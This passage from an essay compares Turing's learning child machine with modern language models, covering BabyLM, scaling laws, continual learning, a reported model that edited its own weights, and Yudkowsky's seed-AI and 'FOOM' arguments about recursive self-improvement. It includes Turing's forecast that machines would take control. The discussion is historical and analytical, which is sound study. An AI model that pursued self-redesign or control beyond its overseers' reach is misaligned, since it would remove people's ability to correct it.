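A child also sees and touches things, and perhaps that makes up for hearing so little. Recent models have something like the sense organs Turing wanted to buy. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe training the same model on about 2 trillion more tokens of text, images and sound. They convert each picture or recording into codes from a fixed list, 131,072 for images and 4,096 for audio, and the network learns to predict the next code just as it predicts the next word. But the model had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens of text before it was given any pictures, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a model that sees from the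 start could learn from less text.

Turing presumably used "work" to mean the teacher's hours. If so, his assumption fails in a different way. If people write a thousand words an hour, 10 trillion words took them 10 billion hours, or 5 million working years, though web text also contains many copies. That is more than a thousand times the three thousand years of labour he had hoped to avoid. Hardly any of it was done for the machine's benefit, and developers mostly got it for the cost of collecting and cleaning it. Turing's estimate allowed for a teacher preparing lessons, and he had no reason to think of using work people had already done for other purposes.

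### Models trained on a child's ration

Since 2023 the yearly BabyLM challenge has asked researchers to train a language model on no more text than a child gets. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. The main limit was 100 million words, which a model could be trained on about ten times. The organisers' own collection consisted of speech to children, other conversation, film subtitles, children's books and Simple English Wikipedia.

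One of the tests, BLiMP, measures how often a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". Guessing would score 50 per cent. Some of the small models did about as well as a Llama model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They did worse than both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. A separate study, which the organisers gave an award, tested whether such models detect when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation, for example by being irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

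The amount of text a child encounters is therefore enough for a model to learn a good deal of grammar, but too little for most of what makes a chatbot useful. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that a model trained only on French picked the right sentence in 85.97 per cent of pairs in a Quebec French test. The best English score among the 2026 challenge's multilingual entries was 80.75 per cent in early May, but the figures can't be compared directly because the tests are different.

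Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to drop some resource-intensive tests by giving the models instructions or examples in a prompt, but the models couldn't learn from a prompt well enough. The organisers cite evidence that the components this requires, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. If so, a model can be taught a task in conversation, from a few examples, only after training on far more language than any child hears.

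The challenge also had an interaction track, very close to Turing's scheme, in which a larger model acted as the teacher. The winning student wrote endings to stories, and the teacher scored them for coherence, readability and creativity, with the scores serving as rewards. The student got 37.6 on the organisers' combined scale, compared with 43.5 for the best model that simply read its 100 million words. The organisers conclude that teaching by interaction doesn't yet work as well as ordinary pretraining. Many entrants tried presenting the easy material first, as a school would, but the best results came from changes to the network or to the training objective.

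Adding pictures did not help either. The only entry in the track that combined text with images scored 19.9, while the organisers' own models scored about 31. The track's design may partly explain this, since entrants had to use image data that someone else had already processed.

In the two text-only tracks, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relation between how much computing a team used and its score. Extra computing is of little use when there is so little text to learn from.

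### Scaling laws

Researchers can estimate how much each ingredient matters. In 2020 a team at OpenAI found that the penalty for prediction errors falls along a smooth curve as the network, the text and the computing grow, over many orders of magnitude. In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average penalty per token, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the penalty that no predictor can remove. The other two terms measure the penalty added by having too few weights and too little training data. DeepMind's values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

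For Apertus the two removable terms are both about 0.08, so its size and the amount it has read are balanced. For a network with 120 million weights and a child's 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens, the size term is 0.7 and the reading term is 2.2, so a BabyLM is held back mostly by having read too little. These figures are rough because both cases lie outside the range of the DeepMind runs, which used between billions and hundreds of billions of tokens.

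In the formula, ten times as much text divides the last term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9, so each halving of that term takes more than ten times as much text.

The OpenAI team had advised spending most of any extra computing on a larger network. The DeepMind team found that weights and tokens should grow in step, at about 20 tokens per weight. Their own model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the weights of the company's earlier Gopher and read over four times as much text, and it did better for about the same computing. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists the figures for a number of recent open models, using the same rule of thumb for operations, and practice has moved on again:

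| Model | Year | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |

Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on far more text for its size than DeepMind recommended. With the same computing, its developers could have reached a lower penalty by training a larger network on less text. But people run a released model billions of times, and a smaller model costs less to run, so training a small model on extra text is sensible.

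Other developers reduce the computation needed to run a large network by using only some of its weights for each token. *ÜberWeb* reports that Trinity Large has 400 billion weights but uses only 13 billion per token. The rule of thumb counts only those 13 billion.

The general form of the 2022 formula has held up, and developers still train small models first and extrapolate from them. The constants are less certain. Researchers at Epoch AI got noticeably different ones when they refitted the formula in 2024, using data points they recovered from DeepMind's published plots. Better training text also changes the constants. The formula predicts how well a model predicts text, but it doesn't cover reinforcement learning or letting models reason at length before they answer, which have taken a growing share of developers' computing since 2024.

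### Architecture or content

Scale matters less in the seed AI picture. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They mostly disagreed about whether one AI could suddenly overtake everyone else. Part of that dispute was over whether a mind's power comes from its architecture or its knowledge.

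Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered more than computing power. A human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, so he inferred that human intelligence doesn't take a hundred times the computing of a chimpanzee's, and that most of the difference lies in the brain's design. This inference is shaky, because a modern believer in scale could argue that tripling a chimpanzee's brain is just the kind of change that produces new abilities, and that people also learn from a culture that chimpanzees don't have.

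Hanson's case came from Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko Yudkowsky greatly admired. Lenat, however, concluded from Eurisko that AI programs learnt slowly mainly because they knew so little, so he started Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts that people typed in by hand. He expected that once Cyc held enough facts, it could ask questions, read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable, and added that if architecture is overrated, a sudden leap through better architecture is less likely.

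Yudkowsky replied that nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. As a test, he suggested replacing every English name in an AI's files with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. He said Deep Blue would still play chess, while Cyc would be left with some simple mathematics. He did not think scale would fix this, and said he would not fear Cyc even if a million programmers worked on it with a computer the size of a moon. Hanson replied that conversation is a kind of action, and that a person who had every word swapped for a random one couldn't converse either.

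A language model's tokens are arbitrary numbers, so if someone replaced every word in the training text with its own random symbol, the network would learn the same relations between the symbols that it learns now, and a user with the key could talk to it. Hanson was therefore right that words and the relations between them can be a basis for useful ability, but Yudkowsky was right that typing in facts was not the way to get it. By 2017 Cyc held about 25 million rules and assertions, the product of more than a thousand person-years of work, and it never learnt to read well enough to take over the job of adding facts.

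In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. New York works because people got a great many details right, and nobody has a theory that would let them design a vastly better city all at once. For the same reason, he doubted that anyone would find a theory of mind that produced huge, sudden gains. The comparison fits the contents of a trained network, which are built up through billions of small adjustments. It fits the program that makes those adjustments much less well, because the same short program now works for text, images and sound.

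### What each said afterwards

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learnt the board game Go from the rules alone. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Yudkowsky wrote that this was evidence for his side of the old debate, because a fairly simple architecture had played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that do one kind of task, such as sorting a list, better than any person, and that one more was little evidence of how close anyone was to general intelligence.

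Both arguments have some force, but neither gives much weight to computing. Zero needed only four specialised chips to play a game, but its training took far more computing, the most of any run in OpenAI's 2018 comparison of the largest training runs. Go also suits a learner that starts with no content, because the program can generate an unlimited number of perfectly scored games. History and cookery have no such supply, so a model that learns about them has to get its content from people.

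After large language models appeared, Yudkowsky argued in discussions published in 2021 that events had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own view had been, because a simple design trained on plain text had picked up abilities that nobody had built in. In 2023 he told the interviewer Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would scale to. This was a concession, since his 2002 chapter had dismissed neural networks as generic tools. In a 2023 essay, Hanson repeated that a sudden leap by one system was unlikely, because the system would have to find a way of improving itself that worked across very many tasks and was far faster than any known method. The essay is mainly about self-improvement and has little bearing on architecture and content.

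### Who saw that scale would matter

Pretrained models are evidence that content matters more than Yudkowsky allowed, which supports Hanson and Lenat. A network with the best available design makes a poor chatbot when trained on as much text as a child encounters, and a good one when trained on 100,000 times as much. Lenat expected that a machine would eventually get most of its knowledge by reading, but he wrongly thought it would have to know a great deal before it could start.

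Yudkowsky counted computing power among the things that determine how fast a mind improves, and he warned that an AI might find a large stock of unused hardware and take it all at once. But he saw hardware as something a good design would exploit. He did not expect people to get so far by buying more of it every year for a design he thought too generic.

Turing did no better, since he was wrong about speed and wrong about the amount of experience by a factor of around 100,000. Proudfoot mentions that in 1952 Turing thought a machine would not succeed in the imitation game for at least a hundred years. This was much more cautious than his 1950 forecast, but it doesn't show that he had changed his mind about hardware.

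The roboticist Hans Moravec, who belongs to neither side of this comparison, came closest. From the 1970s he argued that AI was progressing slowly mainly because computers were too weak. In the late 1990s he estimated that matching a brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second, based on how much computing a program needs to do the retina's job, and he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. The date was a good guess. But Moravec was writing about the power of the machine, and I know of nothing in his forecasts, or in Turing's or Yudkowsky's, suggesting that it would need to read more than a million years' worth of words.

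## What the learner changes in itself

Pretraining changes a language model's weights but not its architecture. In that respect the model resembles Turing's child machine as Bostrom summarised it, a more or less fixed design that fills up with content, whereas a seed AI redesigns itself. Bostrom's summary makes the machine more passive than Turing did. In 1947, 1948 and 1950 Turing wrote about machines that alter their own instructions, and in 1951 he described a pupil that eventually revises part of its learning method.

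### A machine that alters its own instructions

In the 1947 lecture, Turing imagined a machine that could modify its own instructions if good reason arose. After some time the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, yet the machine might still get the results its designers wanted, only much more efficiently. In Proudfoot's account, Turing thought a child machine also grows up this way, by starting to modify its instructions and make its own choices.

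Turing did not think a machine's ability to change its own instructions was the hard part. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) quotes his remark that self-alteration provides a mechanism for learning, "but this of course does not get us very far." A program can make its instructions worse as easily as it can improve them.

In his 1948 report, Turing considered a computer like his own design, the Automatic Computing Engine, in which instructions occupy large parts of the store. He wrote that whenever the machine's own operations altered the contents of those parts, one would naturally speak of the machine "modifying itself". He called all its other operations normal, and regarded it as the same machine as long as it performed only those.

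Turing also called this way of talking "nonsensical", though convenient. By his definition, a machine is the complete set of rules that take it from each possible state to the next, and the contents of the store are part of the state. Suppose the store holds the instruction "add 1", and another instruction changes it to "add 2" after ten rounds. Someone watching the total would say the machine had changed its rule, but the full table of states provided for the change from the start. Whether a machine modifies itself therefore depends on which part of the store we count as "the machine", and Turing warned that the idea is of little interest unless people make that choice carefully.

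### The Constitution of the United States

In 1950 Turing noted that a learning machine may seem paradoxical. Its rules of operation should describe completely how it will react, whatever its history, so learning should not be able to change them. He answered that these rules do stay fixed, and that the rules learning changes are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

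Turing did not develop his parallel with the US Constitution any further. Presumably the Constitution stands for the machine's fixed rules, and the laws Congress passes stand for what the machine learns. Congress can repeal a tax law without changing the procedure the Constitution sets for passing laws. Turing's P-type machine had worked this way, since training filled in its table but never altered the rules for filling it in.

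Turing's parallel is with the US Constitution, which Americans have amended 27 times by a procedure it sets out itself. Taken literally, the parallel allows for a machine whose basic rules also change, rarely and in a prescribed way. Such a machine would be partway to a seed AI. Turing probably didn't mean this much, since he had just called the rules of operation "quite time-invariant", and a single sentence is weak evidence of his view.

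A passage earlier in the 1950 paper is better evidence. Turing answered the claim that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought by saying that a machine can help to make up its own programs and predict the effect of changes to its own structure. It can observe the results of its behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. He thought these were "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". He didn't connect the passage with the child machine, but a machine that can predict the effect of changing its own structure has the beginnings of the self-understanding that Yudkowsky later required of a seed AI.

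### The memory and its indexes

Turing's most detailed account of what a learning machine would change is in the 1951 talk. The machine has a memory, a chronological list of everything said to it, everything it has said, and every move it has made in its games. It also has what he called "indexes of experiences". One might list words alphabetically, with the times at which each occurred, so that the machine can look them up in the memory. Another might list patterns that have come up on a Go board.

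To decide what to do next, the machine looks up features of its present situation in the indexes, finds what it did in similar situations and how that turned out, and chooses accordingly. Suppose a corner pattern has come up in nine games. In six of them the machine played one move and won twice, and in the other three it played a different move and won every time. The index leads to all nine games, so the machine plays the second move.

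A new situation will resemble past ones in several ways, and these may point to different actions. Turing said a crude rule would do at first, such as taking the action with the most votes in its favour. Very late in its education, the machine would probably have used some index to investigate for itself how to choose, and found a much more sophisticated rule. By then its memory might also include important parts of its own internal states, so it would begin to remember its past thoughts. It could then develop new kinds of index from regularities it had noticed in the old ones.

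By the end, a pupil like this has changed how it looks things up and how it weighs what it finds, and both changes affect everything it learns afterwards. It has not changed the machinery that keeps the list and consults the indexes. Yudkowsky's division between weak and strong self-improvement doesn't quite fit, but these changes are closer to the weak kind. In a passage Proudfoot quotes, Turing hoped for a "snowball effect" where each thing the machine learns makes the next one easier. This is also closer to weak self-improvement, and is much the same process as Yudkowsky's example of human culture.

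### Looking things up in a language model

For a language model, the fixed rules are the architecture and the training program. Training changes the weights. After release, only the context changes, which is the text the network receives as input, including the conversation so far. In the terms of Turing's 1948 report, a computer modifies itself when it trains a network and performs only normal operations when it runs a released model.

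A model can still pick up something new from its context, which is called in-context learning. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, invented facts and asked Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, questions about them. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model got 4 per cent of the questions right without the relevant fact and 91 per cent with it in the prompt, although no weight had changed. The grading was lenient, since any answer containing the relevant fact counted as right.

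The part of the transformer that makes this possible is called attention, and it works rather like one of Turing's indexes. At each position the network calculates a list of numbers that describes what to look for, and compares it with a list for every earlier position. Each comparison gives a score s, and the scores become shares:

share of position i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … )

If three earlier positions score 2, 1 and 0, the network mixes their information in proportions of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Attention weights the votes that Turing's crude rule simply counted. The components that search for an earlier occurrence of the current word closely resemble his alphabetical index of words.

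Retrieval follows Turing's scheme more directly. A program cuts a collection of documents into passages and calculates a list of numbers for each, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the program finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's and pastes them into the context. Products that save notes from earlier conversations can search them in the same way, which gives the model a chronological memory with an index.

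Turing's indexes lead to outcomes as well as events, so the machine can look up which of its earlier choices went badly. Attention finds only what the text contains, so the network has no record that an answer failed unless someone has written it down. The context is also limited. Several current models accept about a million tokens, or some 750,000 words. A child hears 23,000 words a day, enough to fill this context in about a month.

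A language model acquires its ability to learn from context during pretraining. Engineers wrote the formula for comparing positions in the text, and pretraining determined what the network looks for. The model therefore has two ways of learning: the training algorithm its builders wrote and the in-context learning that training produced. The second is something like the improved rule that Turing expected his pupil to work out for itself. But Turing's pupil could keep improving its rule, whereas a model's way of learning from context is fixed along with its weights at release.

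### Why released weights stay frozen

The main difference between Turing's pupil and today's models is that his pupil never stops learning. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes the effect on companies, whose models "must be guided repeatedly, as though they were new employees". The article is about a start-up that sells a remedy, but the complaint is common.

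Developers have reasons for freezing the weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of further learning is lost certification, not the computing it requires. Once a model is out, people test it, review its safety and build software around it. All of that work applies to one exact set of weights, so changing them puts the results in doubt. Millions of people also share the same weights, so if conversations changed them, one user's mistakes or secrets could turn up in another user's answers.

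Turing's arrangements partly addressed the first worry. In the 1951 talk, he gave the machine a mechanic as well as a schoolmaster. If the mechanic suspected a malfunction, he could put the machine back to an earlier position and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there. Developers likewise save copies of a network during training and can return to them.

A remaining technical obstacle is that training a network on something new tends to damage what it learnt before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the network uses the same weights for different problems, which is also why practice on one algebra problem helps with the next. Michie's matchboxes shared nothing, so they could not forget in this way. Turing accepted some forgetting as natural, writing that learnt processes do not give completely certain results and that "if they did they could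 not be unlearnt".

### Writing twenty facts into a model

O'Neill and colleagues measured how badly a model forgets when it learns lessons one at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts in succession. For each fact, they froze the network and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional numbers that adjusts the existing weights. They then merged the adjustment into the weights before training on the next fact.

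In one version of the experiment, the training examples repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. In another, each fact came with 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences, and contrasts with ordinary beliefs. The researchers then tested the model on new questions, some of which required it to use the fact. One question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, and the correct answer was no, because the cold would melt it.

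After the twentieth fact, they asked about the first nineteen and counted only answers that gave exactly the right conclusion. The model trained on repeated statements got 1 per cent right, and the one trained on varied examples got 46 per cent. The marking was stricter than for the 91 per cent with a fact in the prompt, so the comparison is rough, but the prompt is clearly still the more reliable place to put a new fact.

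It would be natural to conclude that a fact taught in varied ways goes deeper. The researchers checked this by varying how they taught one original fact and, separately, how they taught the ten that came after it:

| Original fact taught by | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the original fact survived depended on how the later facts were taught, and hardly at all on how the original was taught. Repeating one sentence apparently does more harm to the rest of the model's knowledge than teaching the same fact in several ways.

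The model trained by repetition also kept some trace of the facts it had forgotten. In 54 cases it failed every question about a fact but still assigned the plain statement of that fact a much higher probability than it had before training. In the median case, 69 per cent of the original rise in log-probability remained. The failures therefore come at least partly from difficulty retrieving what the weights still hold.

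A pupil might meet about twenty facts in one history lesson, and even with the best of these methods, the model had lost more than half of its twenty by the end. The model is small, and larger ones may do better, but a method that loses facts this quickly could not support the kind of education Turing had in mind.

### Other ways to keep a model learning

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere compared eight methods on a slightly larger model, Qwen3-8B. Some methods changed its weights and others changed only what surrounded them. The model learnt to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. The researchers measured forgetting by

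backward transfer = average, over the earlier subjects, of (final score − score just after learning that subject)

If a model scored 60 on tools and 70 on finance just after learning each, and 40 and 66 at the end, its backward transfer would be (−20 − 4)/2 = −12.

One of the methods, GEPA, leaves the weights unchanged and repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions. It raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent, then lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote the instructions for biology. A model with frozen weights can therefore still forget if its instructions are overwritten. The best method at accumulating subjects trains the weights while keeping the model close to its own previous answers. It was the only one of the eight to finish all three subjects at or above its starting scores. But methods that hold a model to its earlier answers were poor at replacing outdated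 facts in a test using successive monthly copies of Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning did best on that test, though it was sensitive to errors in the reward. A pupil has to keep most of what it knows and give up what is no longer true, and no method did both well.

Researchers at Google have tried to keep new knowledge physically separate from old. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes their "sleep" method, which builds on work they published in November 2025 on networks whose parts learn at different speeds. While awake, the model holds new information in a fast, short-term part of the network. During sleep it takes no input. The program activates unused weights, transfers the new information to them, and has the model rehearse on examples it generates. In the developers' own test on a series of unfamiliar languages, the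 model forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones.

Another approach, a Georgia Tech method called Synapse, uses a second language model to turn news into articles, questions, and right and wrong answers for further training. Inc. Russia reports that it raised Gemma 3's accuracy on questions about invented future events to 79 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for an alternative method. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact figures, such as the wind speed of an imaginary hurricane, and looking those up in a database still worked better. That suggests using further training to teach a model what events mean and storing the numbers in an index, which is close to the division Turing sketched in 1951.

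The most literal case of a machine modifying itself in the 1948 sense dates from November 2026. According to The Rio Times, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other American universities gave a model access to its own 27 billion weights and its marked answers to practice mathematics problems. They switched off the usual training tools, so the model had to choose which weights to change. It could test an edit up to twenty times before submitting or withdrawing it.

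The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. In eight reported sessions, the model submitted only three edits, one of which made no significant difference. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Nobody had replicated the work when the article appeared. These results fit Turing's 1947 caution, since being able to alter its weights did not take the model very far.

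### A student at fifteen

Some researchers think the frozen model is a passing stage. In an interview with Patel published on 25 November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, argued that pretraining had misled people into thinking of general intelligence as something a system has in full on the day it is released. Humans would not meet that standard, he said, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continuing to learn.

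He imagined releasing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", a great student who doesn't know much. After release, it would learn to be a programmer or a doctor through a period of trial and error. Deployment would be "a process, as opposed to you dropping the finished thing".

This is the closest any leading developer has come to Turing's proposal, though Sutskever would start with an adolescent and Turing with a newborn. Sutskever also expects the learner to learn on the job, without a teacher. He did not say how to build such a learner. He said later in the interview that current methods would go some distance and then stall, and that nobody yet knows how to build their replacement.

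Patel saw two ways such a learner might become far more capable than any person. It might become good enough at machine-learning research to improve its own learning algorithm, which is the seed AI's route. Or many copies might learn different jobs and pool what they had learnt, which human colleagues cannot do. The combined model would then surpass everyone without any change to its design. Sutskever thought that wide use of such systems would probably bring rapid economic growth, but that its speed was hard to predict.

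### What a seed AI would change

Training, in all of these projects, can be written as

new weights = U(old weights, experience)

where U is the learning algorithm. The Google method has an elaborate U and the twenty-fact experiment a simple one, but in both cases people wrote it and it stays the same while the weights change. The Google researchers state this themselves, describing a fixed architecture and training rules that humans define. The Illinois model bypassed its learning algorithm and edited the weights directly, which left the algorithm no better than before. Copies that pooled their experience would also leave U alone.

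A seed AI would change U. It might find a learning rule that needs only a hundredth as much text, or replace attention with something better, and then use the improved design to look for the next improvement. Programs that rewrite their own code are an early step toward this.

| | Turing's pupil (1950–51) | Released language model | Seed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of events | grows throughout | context, usually cleared after a conversation | grows throughout |
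| Way of looking things up | pupil adds new indexes | fixed at release | AI can change it |
| Knowledge and habits | change throughout | weights, fixed at release | AI can change them |
| Learning algorithm | fixed, except the rule for weighing past outcomes | engineers change it between models | AI can change it |
| Architecture | experimenter changes it between pupils | engineers change it between models | AI can change it |

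Turing's answer to the paradox also applies to the seed AI. The seed AI's processors carry out the same elementary instructions whatever program it writes, at least until it designs new processors. So it too has rules that stay fixed while it learns, though far fewer than the child machine has.

A neural network's weights are fitted to one particular arrangement of layers and are of little or no use in a substantially different one. A language model that redesigned its own architecture would have to train the new network largely from scratch, which would take months for a model the size of Apertus, or train it to imitate the old one.

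## Who improves the learner's design

Turing gave people the job of improving the learner's design. In his comparison with evolution, an experimenter changes the structure of one child machine after another and judges each result in place of natural selection. This cycle forms an outer loop around each machine's learning. Engineers choose the changes for language models, whereas a seed AI would choose its own.

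Turing hoped his loop would be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to tell sooner which machine is better. An experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can also probably think of a change that will help, rather than wait for a lucky mutation.

Turing did not account for how long each trial would take. If educating a machine took as long as educating a child, an experimenter could test only two or three designs in a career. The Swiss group estimated that repeating the Apertus run would take 90 days, which would still allow only four full-sized trials a year.

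In his 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky took much the same view of evolution, describing it as design and testing with an intelligence of zero. Evolution is especially bad at making changes that help together but do harm separately. If two such mutations each occur in one birth in a million, they occur together in one birth in a trillion, and selection removes either one that appears alone. For example, DNA uses 64 three-letter codes for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving a spare code to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would also garble existing genes unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Human designers routinely make coordinated changes. Turing would have agreed with this, but Yudkowsky also asked why the designer should always be human.

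### The case for handing the job to the machine

Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex who has to work pixel by pixel. Builders might give an AI a sense for code as direct as human sight. Like other computers, the AI would also not get bored, it could do billions of simple steps a second where a neuron fires at most about 200 times, and its owners could add hardware. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years, while the human line took about five million years to evolve a prefrontal cortex six times as large as a primate of our size would normally have.

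These advantages would make the machine a good engineer. The argument for a seed AI adds that this engineer would be working on itself. In the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published, Yudkowsky set out the causes of human achievement on five levels:

- natural selection, which designed the brain;
- the brain's own methods of processing information, which nobody can observe directly;
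- knowledge about how to find things out, such as scientific method;
- ordinary knowledge, such as how gravity works;
- particular problems, such as building a bridge.

People have improved everything on the lower three levels, but they have never rewired the upper two. If someone asks an AI to write a better method of storing and retrieving memories than the one it uses, the task is a particular problem on the lowest level, like the bridge. But solving it changes the AI's own way of thinking, which is on the highest level, and the changed AI takes on the next problem.

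Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that the size of the first gain matters less than whether it sets off others, as with a row of dominoes. A young AI would understand only small parts of itself, and programmers would have to supply simple measures of success for each part. He described four stages in the division of labour:

1. The AI does no more for its programmers than an ordinary programming tool would.
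2. It improves a handful of its own components, but its contribution is small beside theirs.
3. It does a significant share of the work, while their creativity still drives nearly all the overall progress.
4. It makes the same kinds of improvement as they do, but they are better at it or have more time.

The obvious next stages are for the AI to match and then exceed the programmers. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew at what point a system could keep improving without people, or how fast it would then improve.

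### Two atomic piles

Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile while answering Lady Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. The comparison was about how minds respond to ideas, not about design. In a pile below the critical size, the disturbance that a neutron causes dies away, and in a larger, supercritical pile it grows. Turing supposed that most human minds are below the threshold, producing less than one idea on average in reply to each idea they receive, and that animals' minds definitely are. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" and did not answer. He called the passage a recitation "tending to produce belief" and did not claim it was a convincing argument.

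Let k be the average number of new ideas that each idea prompts. One idea then leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on. If k is less than 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

Let k be the number of new ideas that each idea produces in a mind. If k is one half, a single idea leads to a total of two, counting the first. If k is 1 or more, the chain never ends.

Yudkowsky used the same comparison in 2008, with numbers from a real pile. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would begin to sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place and the control rod far enough out, each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 others to split. The intensity doubled every two minutes, so it would have grown about 16,000-fold over the 28 minutes the pile ran.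 If the average had been 0.9994, one neutron would have led to about 1,700 in all before the reaction died out.

Yudkowsky's k is the number of further improvements that follow from each improvement an AI makes to itself. His example of a low k is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20 per cent faster and uses the time saved to look for more speed-ups. If k is 0.2, each pass adds a fifth as much as the one before. The total gain is 24 per cent after the second pass and 24.8 after the third, and it never exceeds 20/(1 − 0.2) = 25 per cent.

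The next table follows a first improvement worth one point.

| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | stops at 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | stops at 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 | grows faster and faster |

The second and fourth rows look like the same kind of process after ten rounds, but after fifty, one has stopped and the other is more than a hundred times as large.

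Improvements to a program vary more than neutrons do. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so k can only be an average over very different steps. The value of k can also change without any new idea. A larger computer gives each improvement to an AI's code a larger effect, just as adding uranium to a pile gives each neutron more atoms to hit.

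Some machines are arguably supercritical already by Turing's measure, since a reasoning model can turn a one-line problem into pages of conjectures and checks. But this doesn't change the model's weights, so the same model, working alone, has a k of zero by Yudkowsky's measure.

Turing did say in the 1951 talk that once machines could think, they would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He thought intellectuals would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

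This outcome is as dramatic as anything in Yudkowsky's writing, but Turing's machines overtake people because they never stop learning and they teach one another. Turing does not mention a machine designing a better one. His forecast is closer to Patel's suggestion that many copies of a model might pool what they learn than to a seed AI.

### All or nothing

Yudkowsky argued from history that a self-improving AI would probably either stop almost at once or improve explosively. Natural selection acted on brains for hundreds of millions of years at a roughly constant rate, and he saw no sign that better brains were getting harder to find. Humans then built up knowledge for thousands of years with brains that changed little, and that knowledge grew exponentially or faster.

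Yudkowsky explained the effect of feedback with a bond that costs $100 and pays $10 a year. Someone who spends the interest has received $100 after ten years, while someone who reinvests it has gained $159. Reinvesting changes y = m × t into dy/dt = m × y, which turns a straight line into an exponential curve. In a seed AI, the gains would also improve whatever produces them, as if the interest raised the interest rate. Yudkowsky thought that only a very particular law of diminishing returns could keep such a process at a moderate speed, so he expected it to "either flatline or FOOM". He did not believe equations this simple could describe a real self-improving AI.

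The weak point in the argument is its assumption that the machine improves without outside help. In a laboratory, people also contribute new improvements in every round. If they contribute ten points a round and k is 0.5, total progress settles at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 points a round. At k = 0.9 it settles at 100. Progress can therefore be fast and steady, yet fade if the people leave. As the AI gets better at research, k might rise gradually over several years, and progress would speed up smoothly without a finely balanced law of diminishing returns. An explosion could still follow if k rose past 1.

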